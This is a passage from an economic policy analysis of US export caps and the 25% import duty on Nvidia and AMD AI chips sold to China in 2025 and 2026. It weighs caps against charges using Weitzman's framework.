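The size of the cap also has little to do with harm. The H200 and the MI325X are similar products, yet Nvidia's ceiling is more than twenty times AMD's because Nvidia sold more chips in the United States. Chips that American owners have since scrapped still count towards the allowance. Every two H200s sold in the United States allow one more sale to China, so if Nvidia earned $15,000 on each Chinese sale, it could lose $7,500 on each of two extra American sales and still break even. The supply condition and the shortage of factory space make this strategy unlikely in 2026, but it would be tempting in a slack market.

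### What officials approved

Licence applications are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in export control law to publish a summary of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) put requests at 3.4 million chips and approvals at more than 879,000. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact figures as 3,444,160 and 879,868, and reports that the approvals covered 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026.

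Officials approved about a quarter of what companies asked for. They appear to have applied a per-buyer limit that is not in the January rule. Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, more than half of the ceiling CNAS estimated, and received approval for 75,000. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* describes a limit of 75,000 chips per approved buyer.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down part of the total. Nvidia received approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD received four approvals of 75,000 chips each, for the ride-hailing company DiDi, the video company Kuaishou, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. That makes 272,000 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips. The breakdown doesn't cover about 308,000 approved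 chips, so Nvidia's total could be as high as 580,000.

| | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated sales by the end of 2025 | 2,000,000 | 73,000 |
| Estimated US sales, at 85% | 1,700,000 | 62,000 |
| Estimated ceiling for China, at 50% | 850,000 | 31,000 |
| Approved by 11 May 2026 | 272,000 to 580,000 | at least 300,000 |

Total approvals are close to CNAS's combined ceiling, but the split between the companies does not fit a separate cap for each product. Nvidia's approvals are well within its limit, while AMD's are nearly ten times its estimated limit. Any one of AMD's four approvals would exceed that limit by itself.

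There are several possible explanations for why AMD's approvals appear to exceed the cap. CNAS's estimate that AMD shipped 62,000 of these chips in the United States may be too low, but AMD would have needed to ship 600,000 to justify its approvals. Officials may have treated the licences as upper limits and planned to apply the cap as chips left the country. The rule restricts exports, and the records mark these licences "Approved, not shipped", so AMD had not broken the cap by receiving them. Or officials may have approved more than their own rule allowed. CNAS had pointed out in January that the administration could approve exports above the threshold whenever it wished, and had called the rule a statement of current policy more than a hard constraint.

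The approvals also drew criticism over the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, former US official Chris McGuire questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review. The department replied that the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants.

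### Beijing's own limit

Approvals led to few deliveries. As of May 2026, no chips had arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that companies had shipped "very few" H200s and equivalents to mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

Beijing had begun to restrict imports as soon as Washington relaxed its own rule. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter, while other officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". No published regulation set out these limits. China had similarly controlled fertiliser exports in 2021 through customs inspections, so officials could tighten or relax the policy from day to day. CNAS suggested that the uncertainty over the H200 helped Beijing by keeping up demand for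 Chinese chips, above all Huawei's, and giving China something to bargain with.

By the summer, the outline of a Chinese quota had emerged. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also from Reuters, cites a July report that officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, possibly under 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for running finished models. Several large internet companies had since received about 10,000 H200s each.

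About 600,000 more chips were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that buyers had to keep most of their licensed chips there, although Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run them.

When two governments each set a cap, the lower one decides how many chips arrive:

imports = the smallest of Chinese demand, the US cap and the Chinese cap

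With a Chinese limit of 200,000 chips and an American cap of 850,000, Washington could cut its cap to 250,000 or double it without changing imports. The low shipments of 2026 therefore show only that Beijing did not want the chips in large numbers, not that the American cap works.

Chinese companies did want H200s. By the end of October a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier. Much of the quota rent went to whoever could get chips past Chinese customs, including middlemen who brought in small quantities by indirect routes. Beijing's limit was probably not the only cause of the increase, since demand for AI computing also grew quickly during the year.

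A slack American cap also lets Beijing decide when the chips arrive. If Chinese officials changed their minds, the chips in Hong Kong could cross the border within weeks, and an American cap of 850,000 would allow all of them. A cap this slack would give little protection to a government that set it because it feared a sudden rise in a rival's computing power.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the announcement came from Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before. She said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and that its forecast included no further sales. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. There may have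 been little point in sending more chips when so many were waiting in Hong Kong, and the chips by then also faced a 25% US charge.

The published numbers are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Kessler had said in July that shipments to both Hong Kong and the mainland were trivial. Nvidia may not yet have booked the stored chips as sales, or some may have come through other sellers. The Hong Kong figure, which rests on unnamed sources, may also be too high.

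A cap on one class of chip does not limit total computing power if buyers can switch to a weaker class that has no cap. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. At list price, the orders were worth over $35 billion, about fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in that quarter.

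### Tiers by size, or a cap on total compute

In March 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a worldwide licensing system with stricter rules for larger chip purchases, and then withdrew it. The main thresholds were 1,000 and 200,000 chips. Such a system is simpler than country allocations, and it focuses officials' attention on the few projects large enough to train a leading model. But like the Diffusion Rule's exemption, it would have given buyers just above a threshold good reason to split their orders.

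A more ambitious proposal would cap China's total computing power relative to America's. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), an essay by Phillips-Robins and Tan, assumes that the Trump administration will sell chips and examines how many it can sell without losing America's lead. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much AI compute as China. They would let exports continue as long as the ratio stayed at about 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

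If U is American compute, C is Chinese compute and r is the ratio to maintain, the largest permitted quantity of exports is

X = U/r − C

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. An 8-to-1 limit on the ratio of American to Chinese compute would allow 2.5 units of exports, a 9-to-1 limit about 1.1, and Moolenaar's 10-to-1 limit none. If American compute then tripled to 300 and Chinese factories raised China's stock to 15, the 8-to-1 limit would allow 22.5 units, while the H200 cap would barely have changed over the same period.

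This approach fits the aim of keeping a lead much better than a cap on one product, because it counts all chips, including the weaker ones that the H200 rule leaves out, and gives new generations no separate allowance. But each unit of compute that China makes for itself reduces permitted exports by one unit, so American sellers such as Nvidia would lose sales fastest when their Chinese rivals were growing fastest.

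Measurement is a harder problem, because officials would have to estimate China's installed chips, factory output, legal imports, smuggling and how long chips last. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. The essay's own range for the current ratio, between 9 and 12 to 1, means that China has between 8.3 and 11.1 units for every 100 American units. Even if everyone agreed on the 8-to-1 target, the rule could therefore allow anywhere from 1.4 to 4.2 units of exports, a threefold difference.

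Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies produce an estimate each year. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that these agencies are not set up for commercial research, and that a wrong estimate would apply to a full year of orders. They would choose a higher ratio if the greater danger is underestimating China, and a lower one if it is needlessly harming American companies.

They would also limit quality, by allowing only chips that match the best one China can make in commercial quantities. The H200 would not qualify, because it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. A limit on quality would still need a good estimate of quantity, because the effects of a mistake last as long as the chips do. For example, DeepSeek's 2025 models probably relied partly on Nvidia chips imported before the 2023 controls.

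## What happened when the United States charged for access?

The US government has twice asked for money in return for allowing chip sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain sales, but Nvidia never paid. In January 2026, the government put a 25% import duty on the H200 and AMD's rival chip. The duty has a firmer legal basis than the revenue-sharing deal and, judging by Nvidia's sales figures, appears to have raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

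### The 15% agreement

In April 2025 the administration stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. In July officials said they would allow the sales, but held back the licences. According to the Tax Policy Center, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump agreed on the 15% payment on 6 August, and the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. Trump told reporters he had first said, "I want 20 percent if I'm going to approve this for you."

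The agreement never became a rule. In late August, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the payment into effect (Fortune, 2025). Huang said there was no signed document either, according to Gizmodo.

Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House investigators under oath in December 2026 that the administration had expressed "an intent or expectation" of payment, according to Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. Teter had replied that Nvidia would not pay without a statute or regulation. The company shipped a few H20s, and Teter said "we didn't pay any 15 percent."

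Nvidia had little revenue to which the 15% share could apply. Game Industry Library (2025), summarising Nvidia's filing for the quarter to 26 October 2025, reports H20 revenue of about $50 million under the new licences, and 15% of that is $7.5 million. One Wall Street research firm had forecast payments of about $2 billion, which would have required more than $13 billion of sales. Teter spoke only for Nvidia, so this testimony does not establish whether AMD paid anything.

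### From a demand for 50% to a charge of 25%

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. Huang described the bargaining in an interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026. Cameron (2026) quotes the transcript in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Huang said that Trump "started at 50 percent", and that he thought this too high and suggested 15%, then accepted Trump's decision on 25%.

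Huang was under oath and had no obvious reason to invent the figure. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". Teter remembered Trump "casting around" and asking what would happen at 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%, while Huang explained the commercial effects. Gooding's account of Teter's testimony does not mention 50%. The two men may have been describing different conversations, but in both accounts the president set the rate by bargaining with the company that would pay it.

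The argument over the rate was mostly about who would get the profit, because a 50% rate would have affected Nvidia more than China. The earlier example of a single dominant seller matches Nvidia's profit margin when a chip costs $7,200 to produce. At that cost, raising the revenue share from 25% to 50% would cut sales from 404,000 chips to 356,000, or 12%. The treasury's revenue would rise from $3.0 billion to $5.7 billion, while the seller's profit would fall from $6.1 billion to $3.2 billion.

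### How the government collects the 25%

The administration combined an export rule with an import duty because no law lets the Commerce Department charge Nvidia a quarter of its Chinese revenue. Both measures took effect on 15 January 2026.

1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. If Nvidia applied to ship chips straight from there to China, it would face the presumption of denial, which the Bureau of Industry and Security kept for exports from abroad.
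2. Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States. The seller therefore has to bring the chips into the country.
3. The importer declares what the chips are and what they are for. Unless they qualify for an exemption, it owes 25% of their import value.
4. An independent American laboratory tests a sample.
5. The chips leave for China under an export licence, and the government keeps the duty.

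The duty comes from a presidential proclamation of 14 January, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Its main text never mentions China. It exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and public bodies, and lets the Commerce Secretary exempt other uses. The duty therefore applies to little except chips passing through the United States.

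The proclamation rules out drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. With drawback, Nvidia could have recovered the 25% duty when it re-exported the goods.

The whole shipment passes through the United States, where the duty can apply to it, because of the limit on where exports may start. The testing requirement alone would not require this detour, since the laboratory may test a sample. Nvidia could in principle send a few chips to the United States and ship the rest directly from Taiwan.

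The duty also covers a narrower range of chips than the export rule. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* sets out two performance windows:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Window that fits the H200 | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Window that fits AMD's MI325X | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |
| Export rule's limits for case-by-case review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |

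A chip with a TPP of 10,000 could qualify for case-by-case review and owe no duty. The export rule keeps Nvidia from designing a new chip to fall between the windows, but older, slower chips can still go to China untaxed if officials license them.

Companies might also avoid the duty by using foreign trade zones, which are sites inside the United States where they can hold goods before the goods formally enter the market. The proclamation fixes the customs status of chips when they enter a zone, but the duty applies only when they are "entered for consumption", the customs term for release into the domestic market. A company could argue that chips tested in a zone and then shipped abroad were never entered for consumption. White & Case and Covington (2026), another law firm, both expect the testing trip to trigger the duty, though Covington qualifies this with "presumably".

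### Why a duty on import value is not a revenue share

A revenue share is a percentage of what the Chinese customer pays for the chip, but an import duty is a percentage of the chip's value when it enters the United States, which can be much lower.

In the earlier example, where each chip costs $10,000 to produce, suppose the seller's American subsidiary buys the chips from a supplier abroad at cost and customs officials accept $10,000 as the value of each. The duty then works like a small flat fee of $2,500 per chip, however much the Chinese customer pays.

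| Charge on the monopolist | Charge per chip | Chips sold | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400,000 | 0 |
| 25% of the sale price | $7,900 | 367,000 | $2.9bn |
| 25% of a $10,000 import value | $2,500 | 375,000 | $0.9bn |

Here the treasury gets 8% of the sale price instead of 25%. If officials value the chip at the price the Chinese customer pays, the duty equals the revenue share. A seller therefore has reason to argue for a low import value, as multinational companies do with other goods.

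The duty is also due earlier, when the chips arrive in the United States, whereas a company owes a revenue share only when it makes a sale. If Beijing then refused to admit the chips, which was a serious risk for the H200, the company would have paid a nonrefundable 25% duty on chips it could not deliver.

The 25% duty applies to products that contain a listed chip as well as to the chip itself. Importing a complete server could therefore mean paying the duty on its ordinary processors, cooling and networking equipment too. That gives sellers a reason to import the chips separately and assemble the servers after the test.

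### Is the duty an export tax?

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the licensing system, also restricts fees for export licences. Teter cited both as reasons not to pay the 15%.

One reply to the constitutional objection was that the companies had volunteered to pay. The Tax Policy Center thought Trump and the companies might be relying on this argument but doubted it would work, because a payment is hardly voluntary if a company cannot get a licence without it. Trump's own description of the talks weakens the argument further.

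A better defence of the 15% would have been that an H20 shipped from Taiwan to China never leaves an American state, so the constitutional ban arguably does not cover it. The statute would still be a problem, because the United States requires a licence for such shipments too. A defender might say that Congress banned only fees for handling an application, not a share of later sales. Teter evidently did not read the statute that narrowly.

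The January duty avoids the word "export". It rests on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict or tax imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department had found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. According to White & Case, the government does not have to show unfair trade or economic injury under this law. The duty also applies to any importer, whereas the 15% was a deal with two companies. That difference mattered to Nvidia. Huang said the company would comply with a charge that went through proper procedures and covered the whole industry, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

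Critics answer that the import is a formality, because an American rule requires the chips to enter the country and the duty exempts nearly all those that stay. Lawfare calls the result an illegal export tax. The new route may even have strengthened the constitutional objection, because chips that once went directly from Taiwan to China now leave from an American state.

The duty is also poorly suited to the purpose stated in the proclamation, which is to encourage domestic manufacturing and reduce reliance on foreign chips. American data centres can still import H200s without paying it, so it gives them no reason to look for a domestic supplier.

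The timing supports both sides. The Commerce Department began investigating chip imports in April 2025, months before anyone proposed a payment for the H20. It sent its report to the president on 22 December, two weeks after Trump announced the 25%, and recommended a 25% duty on a very narrow category of chips. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says officials devised the tariff after Teter warned that a direct payment had no legal basis. "They were trying to do something illegal," Meeks told the broadcaster MS NOW, according to *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* (Palmer, 2026). Meeks is a political opponent describing someone else's testimony. Teter's transcript supports his account of the warning but, as Gooding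 points out, does not show that the administration unlawfully collected the 15%.

As the company that pays the duty, Nvidia is best placed to challenge it in court, but it has little reason to sue. It depends on officials for future licences, and it would rather pay 25% than be banned from selling. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same rate on its newer Blackwell chips.

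### How much money came in

Press accounts of the two interviews give no total for the 25% duty, so Nvidia's sales are the best guide to how much it raised. The company sold almost nothing under the arrangement in the first half of 2026. Nvidia assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China when it forecast the quarter that began in late January. After the government had approved H200 licences, Huang said that a later forecast also assumed none, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*.

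Licensed sales finally reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Assuming every chip passed through the United States, the duty was $600 million if customs officials used the sale price, or $200 million if they used an import value of a third of that price. Nvidia stopped shipping in November, so the duty revenue has probably stopped for now.

Customs receipts could also help settle how many H200s reached Hong Kong. At $30,000 a chip, duty on the 600,000 that Reuters' sources described would be $4.5 billion, enough to stand out in the government's monthly accounts.

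Even that would be small relative to the US budget. The Tax Policy Center compared the $2 billion forecast for the 15% agreement with the $4.1 trillion that the 2025 budget law added to the fiscal gap. The possible revenue is much larger. Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year, and a quarter of that would be $25 billion.

### Did the charge reduce sales or help Huawei?

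The Tax Policy Center predicted that a charge would raise the price of American chips in China, reduce sales, encourage smuggling and speed up the move to Chinese chips. The H20 agreement provides no evidence on these predictions because Nvidia did not pay, and the H200 duty provides only weak evidence because Beijing was restricting imports at the same time.

The limited evidence suggests that the charge did little to reduce demand. Companies sought licences for 3.4 million chips even though a 25% payment was expected. Some of those requests were probably inflated, since a company that expects officials to cut its allowance has reason to ask for more than it needs. But unless actual demand was far below the requests, one of the two governments limited sales, rather than the charge. This fits the theory that a dominant seller with a high margin absorbs much of a revenue share.

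Prices in China support the same conclusion. By October the asking price of a server with eight H200s had risen by about $600,000 in a year. The 25% duty on eight chips at $30,000 each is $60,000, so it could explain at most a tenth of the increase. Buyers who would pay three times the old price were not turning to Huawei to avoid the duty.

Since Beijing's limit already set the quantity, Nvidia or a reseller, rather than the final buyer, probably bore the charge out of its margin. Huang's efforts to lower the rate are weak evidence that Nvidia expected to bear at least part of it. "Of course, we would like it to be lower," he told the committees. Nvidia would also have wanted a low rate if it planned to pass the charge on, because higher prices might lose it customers.

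Chinese buyers turned towards domestic chips, but mainly for reasons other than the charge. Beijing was already discouraging H200 purchases when the duty took effect. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Huang has long blamed export controls as a whole for the growth of Chinese rivals (Fortune, 2025), and in December 2025 he told reporters that China would not accept weakened chips. His complaints were about restrictions and chip quality. A charge could still help Huawei if Beijing opened the market.

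### Does the revenue bias licensing decisions?

A licensing official should weigh the benefit of a sale to the country against the harm it may do. Once each sale also brings in money, the government has a reason to approve some that it would otherwise refuse. If B is the benefit of selling one chip apart from the payment, H the expected harm, P the price and t the government's share, an official who counts the revenue approves when

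B + tP > H

If the government takes 25% of the price of a $30,000 chip, it collects $7,500 per chip (tP). An official who counts that revenue would accept up to $7,500 more harm per chip than one who ignores it.

Whether this is a mistake depends on who pays the $7,500. If Chinese buyers pay it, the United States gains that money and it belongs in the sum. If it comes out of Nvidia's profit, one group of Americans is largely paying another and the country is little better off, though the revenue still looks like a gain to the government. The H200 market of 2026 seems closer to the second case, at least where Nvidia rather than a trader absorbed the charge.

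Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, objected to the 2025 agreement, saying, "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue." After the H200 decision, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). The Tax Policy Center says that the government shares in the companies' revenue but not their risk, and might favour its partners over their competitors. It also warns of corruption, because officials who choose which products to charge can grant exceptions to companies with political influence. Members of Congress have questioned Nvidia's $25 million contribution to Trump's White House ballroom, although the donation does not show that anyone traded a licence for it.

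The administration argues that the sales are worth allowing even without a charge. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security," Jeffrey Kessler said when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the H200 rule. On this view, a controlled sale keeps Chinese customers on American technology, and the charge gives the public part of a profit that would otherwise go to the company. Kress similarly argued for Nvidia in 2025 that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy.

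The order of events in 2025 only partly supports the critics. Officials announced in July that they would allow H20 sales, before Huang and Trump agreed on a payment, so it is not clear that the payment caused the change of policy. The approvals two days after the agreement suggest that it prompted the government to issue the licences. But Fortune's report on Nvidia's results dates the first licences to July, which would weaken that link too.

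Later decisions suggest that the government did not put revenue first. Officials left about 2.6 million of the requested chips unapproved. At $7,500 each, the duty on those would have been $19 billion. Officials may have expected Beijing to block the chips anyway, in which case leaving them unapproved gave up little revenue. In November 2026 the administration also tightened its controls on remote access. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Lutnick had repeatedly held up curbs on Nvidia's sales that Trump had approved. A wish to protect the duty is only one of many possible reasons for such a delay.

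The risk of bias is greatest when the same person sets the price and decides whether to allow the sale. Trump negotiated both the rate and the permission. Customs officers collect the duty and Commerce officials review the applications, so neither group gains directly from an approval. The 25% charge also gives the government a financial reason to allow sales of better chips, because it would collect more on a Blackwell than on a cheaper H200. Huang told the committees that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America.

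In December 2026 Trump said he had thought about having the government take a stake in Nvidia. A shareholding would extend the government's financial interest from the one group of export licences covered by the 25% duty to all of Nvidia's profits, including those that depend on how strictly the government regulates chips at home.

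## Which works better when harm and demand are uncertain?

If officials know what buyers will pay, they can reach the same number of chips with a cap or a charge, but in practice they have to choose before they know. Few officials setting a quota or a fee in late 2025 would have planned for the threefold rise in H200 server prices that followed in China. An unexpected rise in demand pushes up the price under a cap and the number of chips sold under a charge. The better choice depends mainly on how quickly the harm grows with each extra chip.

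### Weitzman's comparison

The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two mistakes in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), using two curves. Marginal value is what users would pay for one more unit of compute, minus the cost of producing it. It falls as users buy more because they fill their most valuable uses first. Marginal harm is the extra expected damage from that unit. The best quantity is where the curves cross, because beyond that point another unit adds more harm than value.

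Suppose marginal value is 100 − Q and marginal harm is 20 + hQ, where Q is the number of chips in thousands and h is the slope of marginal harm. Both curves are in thousands of dollars per chip, so losses are in millions of dollars.

In the first case, h = 0.25, and officials expect the curves to cross where 100 − Q = 20 + 0.25Q, which gives Q = 64 and a marginal value of 36. They can cap sales at 64 or set a charge of 36. Demand then turns out 20 higher than expected, so marginal value is 120 − Q and the best quantity rises to 80.

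- **The charge.** Users buy until 120 − Q = 36, so they take 84, which is 4 too many. The last unit does harm of 41 and is worth 36, a gap of 5. The gap narrows steadily to zero at 80, so the loss is the area of a triangle: ½ × 4 × 5 = 10.
- **The cap.** Sales stay at 64, which is 16 too few. The next unit would be worth 56 and do harm of 36, a gap of 20. The loss is ½ × 16 × 20 = 160.

When h = 4, officials expect marginal value and marginal harm to both equal 84 at Q = 16, and the same surge in demand raises the best quantity only to 20. With a charge of 84, users buy 36, which is 16 too many. The last unit is worth 84 but does 164 of harm, so the loss is ½ × 16 × 80 = 640. A cap of 16 allows 4 too few. The next unit would be worth 104 and do 84 of harm, so the loss is ½ × 4 × 20 = 40.

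| Slope of marginal harm | Best quantity | Quantity under charge | Loss | Quantity under cap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80 | 84 | 10 | 64 | 160 |
| 4 | 20 | 36 | 640 | 16 | 40 |

If demand is instead 20 lower, the losses are the same except under the charge when h is 4. In that case no buyer will pay 84, so sales fall to zero, 12 below the best quantity, and the loss is ½ × 12 × 60 = 360.

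A general formula holds for shocks too small to stop sales altogether. Let v be the slope of marginal value, ignoring its minus sign, and e the size of the demand shock. The best quantity moves by e/(v + h). Under a charge the actual quantity moves by e/v, which is too far, and under a cap it does not move at all. Each loss is ½(v + h) times the square of the error in quantity:

loss under the charge = e²h² / (2v²(v + h))

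loss under the cap = e² / (2(v + h))

Subtracting the first from the second, and averaging over all possible shocks, gives the advantage of the charge:

σ²(v − h) / (2v²)

Here σ² is the variance of the demand shock (its average squared size), which is 400 in the example. With v = 1, the advantage is 150 when h is 0.25 and −600 when h is 4, matching the differences in the table. A charge is better when marginal harm is flatter than demand, and a cap is better when it is steeper. Larger shocks increase the loss from choosing the wrong one but do not change which one is better.

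### What the formula assumes

Weitzman assumes that both curves are straight lines near the expected optimum, and that the shock moves marginal value up or down without changing its slope. Officials set the cap or charge before they know the shock and cannot revise it for some time, while users know what compute is worth to them. He also assumes that the shocks to demand and harm are unrelated. Uncertainty about harm then doesn't affect the choice between a cap and a charge, because officials who misjudge harm would set either one equally badly.

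The formula also assumes that sellers compete, which poorly describes the AI chip market. A monopolist facing a straight demand line responds to a surge in demand partly by raising its price, so its sales grow only half as much as those of competing firms. When h is 4, a charge of 68 would lead a monopolist to sell the intended 16. After the surge it would sell 26, compared with 36 for competing firms, and the loss would be 90 instead of 640. A cap would still be better, with a loss of 40, but by a much smaller margin.

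For exports to a rival, a more important assumption is Weitzman's counting of users' gains as benefits. A US official may count only what American companies and the treasury receive. If sellers compete and Americans collect the whole quota rent, the charge's advantage over the quota becomes −σ²h / (2v²). This is negative whenever marginal harm rises with quantity, and when h is 0.25, an advantage of 150 becomes a disadvantage of 50. Under a quota, a surge in foreign demand raises the price of every chip, so the exporting country gains without shipping more. The economists' case for charges is therefore weaker for a government that gives no weight to its foreign customers' welfare.

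Separate quotas for each buyer have a further drawback: they stop chips from moving to whoever needs them most, even when changes in buyers' demand largely cancel out in the total. If ten buyers' demands rise and fall independently, Weitzman's extension to many users implies that a charge works better than ten separate quotas unless the marginal harm curve is more than ten times as steep as the demand curve. An AI boom raises everyone's demand at once, however, so the changes would not cancel out fully. US officials appear to have set separate quotas, at 75,000 chips a buyer. Tradable licences would let the chips move, though officials may want different limits for buyers who pose different risks.

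### Is the harm curve steep or flat?

The argument for a steep curve is that harm may jump once computing power reaches a threshold. One of Weitzman's examples is the level of offence that "just overcomes a given defence". A rival's computing power might do little damage until it is enough to break into well-defended networks or to direct weapons better than the other side can. Around that point a few more chips could matter a great deal, and a charge would let a surge in demand push the rival past the threshold.

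On the other hand, AI chips number in the millions, and one more makes almost no difference to what a country can do. If each doubling of compute adds about the same capability, each extra chip adds less than the one before. Marginal harm would be flat or falling, so a charge would do better than a quota.

Comparisons between models give some support to the flat case. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best Anthropic model scored 1,503 in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, while Alibaba's best scored 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. A 54-point gap means that voters would prefer the Anthropic model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time. The United States had roughly ten times as much compute as China, but people rated its best model only modestly higher.

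That evidence has limits. People voting on everyday answers do not test models for military use or hacking. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, so national compute totals also misstate what each developer could use. A country with more compute can also run more copies of a model, which matters for any harm that depends on scale.

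Even if there is a sharp threshold in what models can do, officials may not be able to locate it precisely by counting chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, support using training compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny, but call it an imperfect proxy for risk. They cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Two developers with the same number of chips could therefore have models on opposite sides of the threshold.

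Officials who are unsure where the threshold lies should also use a flatter marginal harm curve. Suppose a rival will do $10 billion of damage once it has enough chips, and the number needed is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 million and 2 million. Each extra chip in that range adds a one-in-a-million chance of the damage, or $10,000 of expected harm, so a charge of $10,000 a chip matches the expected harm throughout the range. If officials instead knew the threshold to within a band of 10,000 chips, each chip in the band would add $1 million of expected harm, and they would want a cap just below the band. A threshold is therefore a strong argument for a cap only when officials know roughly where it is.

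Officials may know too little about harm and demand even to assign probabilities. *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) compares carbon taxes with permits by their worst expected cost across all the probabilities that the evidence allows. If the evidence gives only upper and lower limits on the cost of cutting emissions, the best permit scheme is at least as good as the best tax, and strictly better if nobody has specific information about how steeply that cost rises. For chips, the equivalent of that steepness is v, the slope of demand. Officials have little information about v, since companies may inflate their requests. But Hill's result depends on judging policies by their worst expected cost. A government willing to work with rough probabilities need not accept it, although Weitzman found that ordinary uncertainty about v also favours caps.

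The choice also depends on the range of quantities involved. A single order is usually small enough for marginal harm to be nearly constant. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. By contrast, the estimated ceiling for Nvidia under the H200 rule was 850,000 chips. It isn't safe to assume that marginal harm stays constant over such a wide range. The evidence best supports a charge for small orders from low-risk buyers and a cap on the total that a rival can acquire.

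### When demand and danger rise together

A new AI model that is much better at finding flaws in software would make chips both more valuable to their users and more dangerous. Shocks to demand and harm would then be linked, contrary to Weitzman's main assumption that they are independent.

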